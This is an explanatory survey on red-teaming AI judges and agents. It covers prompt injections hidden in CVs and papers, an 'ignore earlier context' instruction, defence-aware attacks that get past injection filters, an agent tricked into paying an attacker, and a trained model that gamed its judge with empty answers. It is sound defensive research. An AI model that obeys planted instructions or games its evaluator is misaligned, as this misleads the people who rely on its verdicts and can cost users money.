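# Testing AI judges and rankers against static and adaptive attackers

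## What are AI evaluators, and who would attack them?

An AI evaluator is a model that judges content by scoring it, choosing the better of two answers, labelling an answer correct or incorrect, or ranking several items. Organisations use evaluators to grade chatbots for public leaderboards, help review scientific papers, screen job applications, order search results and supply the training signal for other models. Human experts set the standard for this work, but they are expensive and hard to find in the numbers now needed. Many evaluators are therefore large language models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge".

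The people and models being evaluated often benefit from a good verdict, so they have a reason to manipulate the evaluator. Researchers measure an evaluator's robustness, or resistance to manipulation, by attacking it themselves. Many run a fixed list of known attacks. But a real attacker can study the evaluator, watch its verdicts and try again, so a test that leaves this out will usually understate the risk.

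### Kinds of verdict

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) sorts evaluations by how many items the model receives at once. In pointwise scoring, the model gives a single item a mark, such as 6 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two items or sometimes declares a tie. Chatbot leaderboards turn many such comparisons into a win rate, the share of questions on which one model's answer beats a reference model's. In listwise ranking, the evaluating model puts more than two items in order. Rankers, the models that order documents, products or candidates by relevance or quality, may work listwise or may score each item separately and sort the scores. Because the order in which two answers appear can sway a comparison, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu et al., 2025), a study of 15 attacks on language-model judges, presents every pair in both orders.

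Those formats often serve for matters of quality, where no single right answer exists. Verification is narrower. The evaluator receives a question $q$, a known correct answer $a^*$ and a response $o$, and decides whether the response agrees with the known answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function with two possible values:

$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

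*CompassVerifier* (2025) makes the same distinction between subjective judgement and objectively checking an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that some judges accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct solution, even when they had a reference answer to compare it with.

Evaluators also differ in where their criteria come from. Here, a judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare responses. *JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts prompted judges, which take their criteria from the prompt and can explain their verdicts, with learned reward functions, which take theirs from training data and usually return only a number. A "reward model" is any evaluator whose verdicts serve as the training signal for another model, so a prompted judge can be one too.

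### One text for instruction and submission

A prompted judge is a function of two things, the operator's instruction and the submitted content. In a notation close to that of Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*,

$$v = J(I \oplus x)$$

Here $I$ is everything the operator supplies (the task, the criteria, the range of marks), $x$ is the submission, $v$ is the verdict, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. The joining can be very simple. One template that Gu and colleagues reproduce consists of an instruction to rate a summary on four dimensions from 1 to 5, followed by blanks for the article and the summary.

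The weakness comes from joining the operator's instructions $I$ and the submission into one string. Suppose an author submits $x = e \oplus d$, an essay $e$ followed by a sentence $d$ that reads like an order to the grader. The model receives $I \oplus e \oplus d$. It would receive exactly the same string if the operator had added $d$ as a reminder after the essay, so the string doesn't show who wrote $d$. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in the content under evaluation and that the model treats as an instruction.

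In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to approve it. The title compares this attack, prompt injection, with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model, however, only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

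Operators can mark off the submission with delimiters or role labels. These help in some settings, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they are not a hard security boundary. One reason, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), is that when a passage's style conflicts with the tags that mark who is speaking, a chat model's internal representation of the speaker follows the style. In tests by Li and colleagues on judges of machine translation, delimiters did not measurably reduce successful attacks.

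Attackers can also inflate a judge's scores without injecting instructions. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) did this by changing only style, such as length and tone. Better separation of instructions from content would not prevent this kind of attack.

### Who gains from a false verdict

Authors may attack an AI evaluator to get a good review or grade. This group includes the job applicant with the doctored CV and the researchers whose manuscripts contained hidden prompts for AI reviewers. Sellers may want a product listing or web page to rank highly, and they compete with other sellers who may be doing the same. Developers may want to win a benchmark, and can tune a model's answers to the judge behind a leaderboard rather than to the people who will use the model.

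The remaining attacker is a model being trained with the evaluator's verdict as its reward. It can exploit the evaluator without intending to, because training makes whatever the evaluator rewards more likely. If the evaluator rewards an empty phrase, the model drifts towards producing it. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem this way, when a model in one of their training runs collapsed into producing openers such as "Solution" and the judge kept marking them correct.

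These attackers have very different opportunities to learn from the evaluator. An author may get one verdict, months after submission. A seller can check a ranking every day, a developer can often query the leaderboard's judge privately before entering, and a model in training gets a verdict on each of many responses. A single robustness figure that ignores these differences will be misleading for some attackers.

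### What the attacker can change and see

Security researchers state such assumptions in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with unlimited powers can always break the system.

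Studies of attacks on evaluators usually use the content-author threat model, in which attackers control only their own submissions. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) distinguishes this model from attacks on the judge's own instructions, which assume that someone has already compromised the evaluation pipeline. Li and colleagues specify that the attacker may put anything into the submitted response, including instructions, but cannot alter the judge's prompt or parameters, tamper with data in transit or read competitors' responses. Encryption and digital signatures do not prevent these attacks, because the malicious text comes from the authorised author.

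The submission includes everything the pipeline extracts from it, even text a human reader would not see. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid white text in the PDFs of papers. The text reached the AI reviewer because the software extracted the words from the file. According to the paper, a system working from page images would have missed it.

Attackers with the same control over their text may still see very different amounts of the evaluator. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of defences for language models, use three levels of access:

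- **Full access to the weights.** The attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would move the output.
- **Access to scores or probabilities.** The attacker can submit any text and see the numbers behind the answer.
- **Access to verdicts only.** The attacker can submit any text and sees just the final output.

For a judge that prints marks from 1 to 10, the printed mark is part of the verdict, and the middle level is the probability that the model gave to each possible mark. Suppose the judge prints 7, and an edit raises the probability of an 8 from 0.30 to 0.38 without changing the printed mark. An attacker who can read the probabilities knows that the edit helped, while one who sees only verdicts learns almost nothing.

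More access does not guarantee a stronger attack in practice. Gradients are a poor guide for changing text, which is made of discrete words, so Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly. Attackers with no access to the target, such as authors who cannot query a conference's AI reviewer, can practise on another model and rely on transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed against.

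A threat model should also specify the attack budget, meaning the queries, computation, time or human effort the attacker may use. Budgets vary widely. Yang and colleagues allow 25 interactions with the judge, while GCG, a gradient-based search, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short suffix. The threat model should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues make this assumption, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. Only small, replaceable secrets, such as a key or fresh random numbers, may stay hidden from the attacker.

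### Static, feedback-driven and defence-aware attacks

In a static attack, the attacker chooses the attempt before the test and does not change it in response to the evaluator or its defence. In a feedback-driven attack, the attacker revises each attempt after seeing the evaluator's output. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker designs the attempt knowing which defence is in place, with or without feedback.

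In an invented example, a student has written an essay that deserves 3 out of 10. The school's AI judge gives marks from 1 to 10, and a filter deletes any sentence that gives the judge an order.

The static attack is an instruction to the grader to award full marks, copied from a web forum. The filter deletes the instruction, and the mark stays at 3.

In the feedback-driven version, the student knows nothing about the filter but has a practice portal that returns a mark for every draft. Adding headings raises the mark to 4, and a more confident opening raises it to 5. The student drops edits that have no effect. After twenty drafts, a paragraph of scholarly references that add nothing to the argument has raised the mark to 7.

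In the defence-aware version, the student has no portal but has read the filter's documentation and noticed that it catches only orders. So the student adds a sentence falsely reporting that two examiners have already placed the essay in the top band. The sentence passes the filter on the first attempt, and the mark rises to 6. With both the documentation and the portal, the student could try twenty wordings of the false report and keep the one that scores 9, even though the essay's argument would be as weak as when it scored 3.

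An attack can thus have either feedback or knowledge of the defence without the other. Papers often use "adaptive" for either or both. In research on image classifiers, it meant knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the word for attacks that an adversary builds after the defence is complete, using what is known about it. Yang and colleagues use it to mean learning from returned scores. Nasr and colleagues expect an adaptive attacker to counter the design of the defence and also to search hard. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a test of AI agents that browse the web, likewise gives its adaptive attacker the defence's decision rules and up to ten rounds of feedback.

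In one study, Zhou and colleagues examine these properties through separate attacks. Their "iterative" attack rewrites the hidden text for up to three rounds in response to a simulated reviewer, while their "adaptive" attack is designed to evade a detector, without any rounds of revision.

Knowing how a defence works can be enough to defeat it, even without feedback. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) studies a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker has planted. Its adaptive attacker runs no search and only makes two formatting choices so that the first filter does not catch the planted documents. On one large collection of Wikipedia passages, the attack's success rate against the full defence rose from 1% to 62%. A test with feedback but no knowledge of the defence might have found that weakness eventually, or might have used up its allowed attempts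 first. Li and colleagues tested several attacks on judges that use feedback, but acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test items on which the attack achieves its stated goal. For $N$ items,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the attack on item } i \text{ achieves its goal}]$$

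where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Everything hangs on the goal. If an attack lifts nine of ten weak essays by at least a point but only four of them to a pass, its success rate is 90% or 40%. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 96% of papers gained at least two points and 42% gained at least three, from the same hidden text and the same reviewer model. Yang and colleagues count any strictly higher score as a success. That is a low bar, since a judge's marks can vary a little between runs with no attack at all.

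Averages over separate attacks can also mislead. Suppose one attack works on the first five of ten essays and another works on the next three. Their success rates are 50% and 30%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each essay succeeds on 80%. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting the result of the best attack on each item.

The false-positive rate (FPR) suits verification. It is the share of wrong or worthless responses that the evaluator accepts as correct:

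$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{wrong or worthless responses accepted}}{\text{all wrong or worthless responses tested}}$$

When Zhao and colleagues submitted a single blank space as the answer to problems from MATH, a collection of school competition mathematics, one specialised verifier accepted it 66.8% of the time. This false positive rate (FPR) should be reported alongside the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, because an evaluator that rejects everything has an FPR of zero.

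Score inflation is a rise in score that no rise in the quality of the content justifies. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the evaluator's scores before and after the attack, and let $u$ and $u'$ be an independent measure of quality on the same scale. Then

$$\text{inflation} = (s' - s) - (u' - u)$$

The student's essay went from 3 to 7 with no better argument, so the inflation was 4 points. If the new references had improved the essay by a point, the inflation would have been 3. Li and colleagues use a version of this formula, with automatic measures of quality for translations and code. Where they have no reliable measure, they treat quality as unchanged and attribute the whole rise in score to manipulation. They also count any positive inflation as a success, so an attack that ruins a translation without changing its score counts too.

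Attacks can succeed often while raising scores only slightly. The seven attacks in that study succeeded against GPT-5 as judge about 83% of the time on average, but the average inflation was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Against the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, one attack, an instruction to disregard earlier context, succeeded almost every time and inflated scores by 8.6 points.

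## Why does a fixed list of attacks understate the risk?

A static test measures how often the attacks on a list succeed. An attacker who can search needs to find only one attack within the budget that works on a given item. The share of items on which at least one attack works is usually higher than the average success rate of the attacks on the list, and it cannot be lower if the search covers the whole list.

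### The best attack on each item

Take $N$ items and a list $L$ of $M$ attacks. Let $z_i(a)$ equal 1 if attack $a$ achieves its goal on item $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the attacker could write and deliver. If $A$ contains the whole list, then

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a\in L} z_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in L} z_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in A} z_i(a)$$

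The left term is the average success rate over the list. The middle term is the share of items that at least one listed attack breaks, and the right term is the share that at least one available attack breaks. The left inequality holds because an average of zeros and ones cannot exceed the largest of them. The right inequality holds because adding attacks to a set cannot lower its maximum.

The average success rate understates the risk more when the attacks work on different items. Suppose a tester runs ten attacks on 100 weak essays, and each attack lifts five essays to a pass, for an average of 5%. An attacker who can try all ten on every essay can get 5% of the essays passed if the attacks all work on the same five, 50% if no two work on the same essay, and about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) if they succeed independently.

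The right-hand figure assumes a perfect search. A real search tries a limited number of attacks and can miss the best one, or even miss an attack on the list. Starting from the list avoids the second problem. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against web-browsing agents, the adaptive attack first tries the injection already on the page and revises it only if it fails. Its successes therefore include those of the fixed set. (Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, and most measurements in this section come from them. The arithmetic carries over to evaluators, but the percentages may not.)

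In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a planted text over six rounds, and the only feedback it receives is how often each version succeeds. It starts from existing attacks but has to return a new one, because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what the rewriting adds. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the fixed attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and the rewritten ones 52.4%. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker could keep whichever worked better.

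A weak adaptive attack can succeed far less often than a fixed list. *SecOPD* (2026) includes tests of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded on 28.9% of examples and a basic adaptive attack on only 5.5%, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that adapting makes attackers weaker. PISmith, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against the target, succeeded on 94.0%.

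### Repeated tries and zero successes

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 tries.

A test can easily miss an attack this weak. An attack that succeeds with probability $p$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate after $n$ failures and no successes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations.

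After 300 tries without a success, the true success rate could still be about 1% per try. It may be far lower, or zero, but at 1% an attacker with 200 tries would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. To rule out a chance above 5%, the tester would need about 11,700 tries without a success.

A long run of failed attacks is evidence only about the kinds of attack that people tried. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and make it leak a secret. Two thousand people took part, and all 6,000 attempts failed. By the same rule, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.05% per attempt, so the chance that at least one of 200 more attempts of the same kind would succeed is at most about 10%. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

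*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, also tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model the assistant ran on. The attacker was a language model that read the target's replies and changed its approach over up to 15 rounds. It succeeded 8.3% of the time across 21 scenarios, but 60% in one of them. The two results are compatible because a success rate depends on the task and the attacker as well as the model.

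### Why real tries are correlated

Real tries are rarely independent. Items differ in difficulty, so a failed try suggests the item is hard and the next try will probably fail too. Attackers also tend to reword the same idea.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attempts by trying five malicious tasks 25 times each. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that average success rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for newer models that show a milder version of the same pattern. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with the 38% expected if attempts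 were independent. For Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, compared with an expected 3%.

The average success rate of a single try cannot show how fast the risk grows with repeated tries. Suppose that average is 1%. If every item has the same 1% chance of being broken, 200 tries on each item will break about 87% of them. If one item in ten has a 10% chance and the rest are immune, the same number of tries will break about 10%.

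Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each item its own success probability $\theta$ and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Tries on the same item remain independent. For large $k$, the expected share of items broken is then approximately

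$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1 - C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where the constants $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the shape of the distribution. The more items there are with a probability near zero, the smaller $\alpha$ is, and the more slowly the surviving items disappear. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had already found a similar power law by experiment, in repeated attempts to make models produce content they are trained to refuse. Its fitted curve forecast success rates from a tenth as many samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes the same pattern in models' repeated attempts at mathematical problems.

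Estimating each item's risk separately can produce the opposite error. Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of breaking an item. The item has about a 61% chance of surviving 100 tries, and a tester who sees it survive might record its risk as zero. Yet 1,000 tries would break it 99% of the time. When Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per item to predict success at 1,000, the item-by-item predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were never too high. Their own method was off by 1.7 points.

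Repeated tries also have to differ from one another. If an attacker resends one text to a model that always gives the same reply, 200 tries amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries.

Attack success can be correlated across cases, so an attacker who breaks one may be able to break many others with little further work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition to hijack AI agents, after which researchers tried the successful attacks on other models and scenarios. Some families of attack often carried over, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones.

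### Four causes of the gap

Averaging explains only part of why static figures are low. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Such gaps have at least four causes.

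Many lists consist of prompts that worked on earlier models, as Nasr and colleagues point out, and developers have since trained newer models to resist them. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 50,000 attempts to disguise requests by encoding, splitting or wrapping them succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, but adaptive attacks that changed how the request was framed still worked. An outdated list can also make a useless defence look good. The fixed attack used by Ma and colleagues succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a filter that did nothing would have appeared to stop almost every attack.

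Developers often train a defence on known attacks and then test it on similar ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, public attack collections are so small that a defence can overfit to them, learning the features of the listed strings instead of what makes them dangerous. They found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack in Ma and colleagues' main tests, but rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. In one case, the fixed attack was a block of orders to the agent hidden in a bill, and PIGuard removed most of it. The rewritten version contained no obvious order and listed the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

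Many tests allow each attack only one attempt. Jain and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when they counted only the attacker's opening move, but 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Some of that rise may come from repetition alone, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. One-try tests can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In an experiment on GPT-4.1-mini by Feng and colleagues, random changes to letters and capitals did worse on the first try than suffixes from a trained attacker model, but had overtaken them by the fifteenth.

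A generic attack may fail against a defence even when a small, deliberate change to the attack would defeat it. One defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON treats this as evidence that the agent is following planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues' automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON works. When given those details, it found attacks that told the model to ignore the planted instructions whenever it was summarising, and success rose to 95%. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including MELON, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

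Extra knowledge doesn't always improve a particular search. When Ma and colleagues gave their optimiser PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimiser had prioritised getting past the filter and produced texts that were worse at steering the agent. A real attacker could have ignored the extra information, so the lower rate reflects a poor search rather than a stronger filter.

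The causes often overlap. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to build new attacks for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks were both more recent and built for this model, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. It does show that a new list built for the target can expose most of the weakness, even without searching for the best attack on each item.

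### Successful and failed attacks as evidence

A single genuine success disproves the claim that no attacker within the threat model can break a system, but disproving a claim such as "at most 5% of items are vulnerable" requires successes on enough items. Failed attacks cannot prove either claim, because nobody can try every possible text. Nasr and colleagues think an experiment can at most try hard to break a defence and fail. Successes also need checking, so they inspected theirs by hand to make sure that the attacks had not merely fooled the automatic scorer.

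How much we can learn from a failure depends on who was searching for attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. In the competition that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and broke each of them at least once. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so recording only that each model was broken would have hidden a real difference in robustness.

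Sometimes an adaptive attacker's search barely gets started. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents and also tests it with PISmith. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never earned any reward during training, so it had no signal for distinguishing promising attempts from hopeless ones. *RAISED* calls such a run "not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims robustness only against static attacks.

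A failed search for attacks is more informative if the same method has succeeded on a comparable target. In *SecOPD*, PISmith succeeded on 97.9% of examples against the undefended model, while a separately trained PISmith attacker succeeded on 9.0% against the model with the new defence. This is good evidence that the defence works against this method. Another method could still do better, so 9.0% is a lower bound on what attackers might achieve.

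### When a fixed list overstates the risk

The inequalities at the start of this section require that the attacker can use every attack on the list, and some lists break this condition. The fixed attack in Ma and colleagues' tests is signed with the name of the agent's user. Someone who knows the user could write it, but someone who plants text in a hotel review for any guest's assistant to read would not know the name. If an AI reviewer works from page images, a test that pastes Zhou and colleagues' hidden text directly into the reviewer's prompt will also show a weakness that a paper's authors could not exploit.

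The share of items that at least one attack breaks can also overstate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker can try several attacks or knows which one to pick. A job applicant may get one submission and no feedback. If ten independent attacks each work 5% of the time, at least one of them works on about 40% of items, but an applicant who picks one at random succeeds only 5% of the time. If applicants can practise on a similar system or share what worked, their chances rise towards 40%.

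A model in training may never produce the string that fools its evaluator, in which case the weakness does no harm in that training run.

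## What did research on image classifiers learn about adaptive testing?

Researchers worked out many of the methods of adaptive testing on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Between 2017 and 2020 they repeatedly broke defences that had passed their developers' own tests. Few of those tests included an adaptive attack at first, but nearly all did by 2020, and the defences still failed.

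### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Suppose a classifier $f$ correctly gives an image $x$ the label $y$. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. On a scale from 0 to 255, researchers often set $\epsilon$ to 8. People can hardly see such a small change, so the correct label stays the same.

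The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs an objective, a quantity for the search to push up or down. Normally this is the loss $L$, which grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. Each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. The projection then pulls back any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. If a pixel started at 100 and $\epsilon$ is 8, a move to 110 becomes 108. The attacker repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

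Testers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A faulty attack leaves this figure high, just as a good defence does.

### Ten detectors

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. An attacker who knew the detector could evade it in all ten cases. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the altered images that evaded each detector looked the same as the originals.

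The original tests had relied too much on weak attacks that did not try to evade detection. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, and the best version of the detector they could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the attacks had altered the edges of the images, which are almost always blank in genuine ones. An attacker could leave the edges alone, and the difference disappeared on photographs.

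Carlini and Wagner's own first attempt also failed against one detector, which classifies an image many times with random parts of the network switched off and rejects it if the results vary too much. They added the detector's uncertainty score to the attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples because the search could not balance the score against the rest of the objective. They then changed the objective to require the same wrong label from many copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector forced attacks to make changes about five times as large, but people still could not see them.

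### Defences that hid their gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, in which the model still makes errors but its gradients no longer help the attacker find them. New attacks reduced six of the seven to between 0% and 9% robust accuracy and left the seventh with 55%.

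Some of these defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. Since the compressed image looks much like the original, an attacker can run the real compression when classifying the image but ignore it when calculating the gradient. A similar approximation cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. PixelDefend cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, and its developers had dismissed attacks on the whole system as too difficult, partly because the gradients vanish over such a long calculation.

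Other defences added randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers tested attacks on a few fixed patterns and considered attacks on many more computationally impossible. But averaging the gradient over random patterns reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

### Warning signs and checks

Some test results should not occur if an attack is working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five as signs of gradient masking:

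- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with full access, even though the better-informed attacker could have copied it.
- Random changes find errors that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on changes succeeds less than 100% of the time, even though the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

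The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turns these signs into checks and adds others. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished searching. If an attack fails even with the defence removed or its randomness fixed, the attack is probably faulty. A new attack should also work on a model already known to be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list blindly, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

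One of the checks exposed a flaw in a defence based on error-correcting codes. If every pixel may move by half the full range, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. This defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit. Its developers cited the fall in accuracy as evidence that they were not masking gradients, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded the opposite in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found a numerically unstable series of calculations in the code. After they removed it and improved the attack's search, accuracy at a much smaller limit fell from a reported 57% to less than 5%.

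### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

That defence was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues selected from leading conferences. They broke all thirteen, at least in part. According to their paper, almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. These attacks were often weak, however, because developers reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

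The table shows five of the results, all on CIFAR-10. Each row compares the two attacks under the same limit on changes.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack | What the original test lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest activations in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Attacks that query the model directly instead of relying on its gradients |
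| Combine several deliberately different models | 48.4% | 0% | Enough steps, larger steps and a second kind of search |
| Blend each image with others before classifying it | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaging the gradient at every step |
| Drop random pixels and reconstruct the image, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Averaging the gradient over the random choices |
| Check the predicted class with a separate detector | 30% | 11% | An objective that matched the attacker's goal |

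Breaking the combination of models required little more than a careful search. Tripling the attack's step size reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points reduced it to 7%, and a different search method found the remaining errors.

Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers of the defence with separate detectors had done everything right, and at first expected it to survive. But the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts, so the attack was using its small allowance of changes on detectors it did not need to fool. Targeting one wrong class at a time fixed the attack.

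### How a changed objective finds hidden errors

Another of the thirteen defences shows in detail how hidden gradients can defeat a standard attack. A network $g$ turns each image into a vector, and the classifier chooses the class whose fixed centre $\mu_i$ is nearest. To run PGD, the developers converted the distances into scores $z_i = -\|g(x)-\mu_i\|$ and then into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The attack tried to increase the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$. Its gradient is

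$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the gradient is close to zero. Tramèr and colleagues found that this classifier's highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the test counts the image as safe.

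But the wrong centres may still be within easy reach. Tramèr and colleagues stopped using probabilities and told the search to minimise the distance to the centre of a wrong class $t$:

$$\|g(x') - \mu_t\|^2$$

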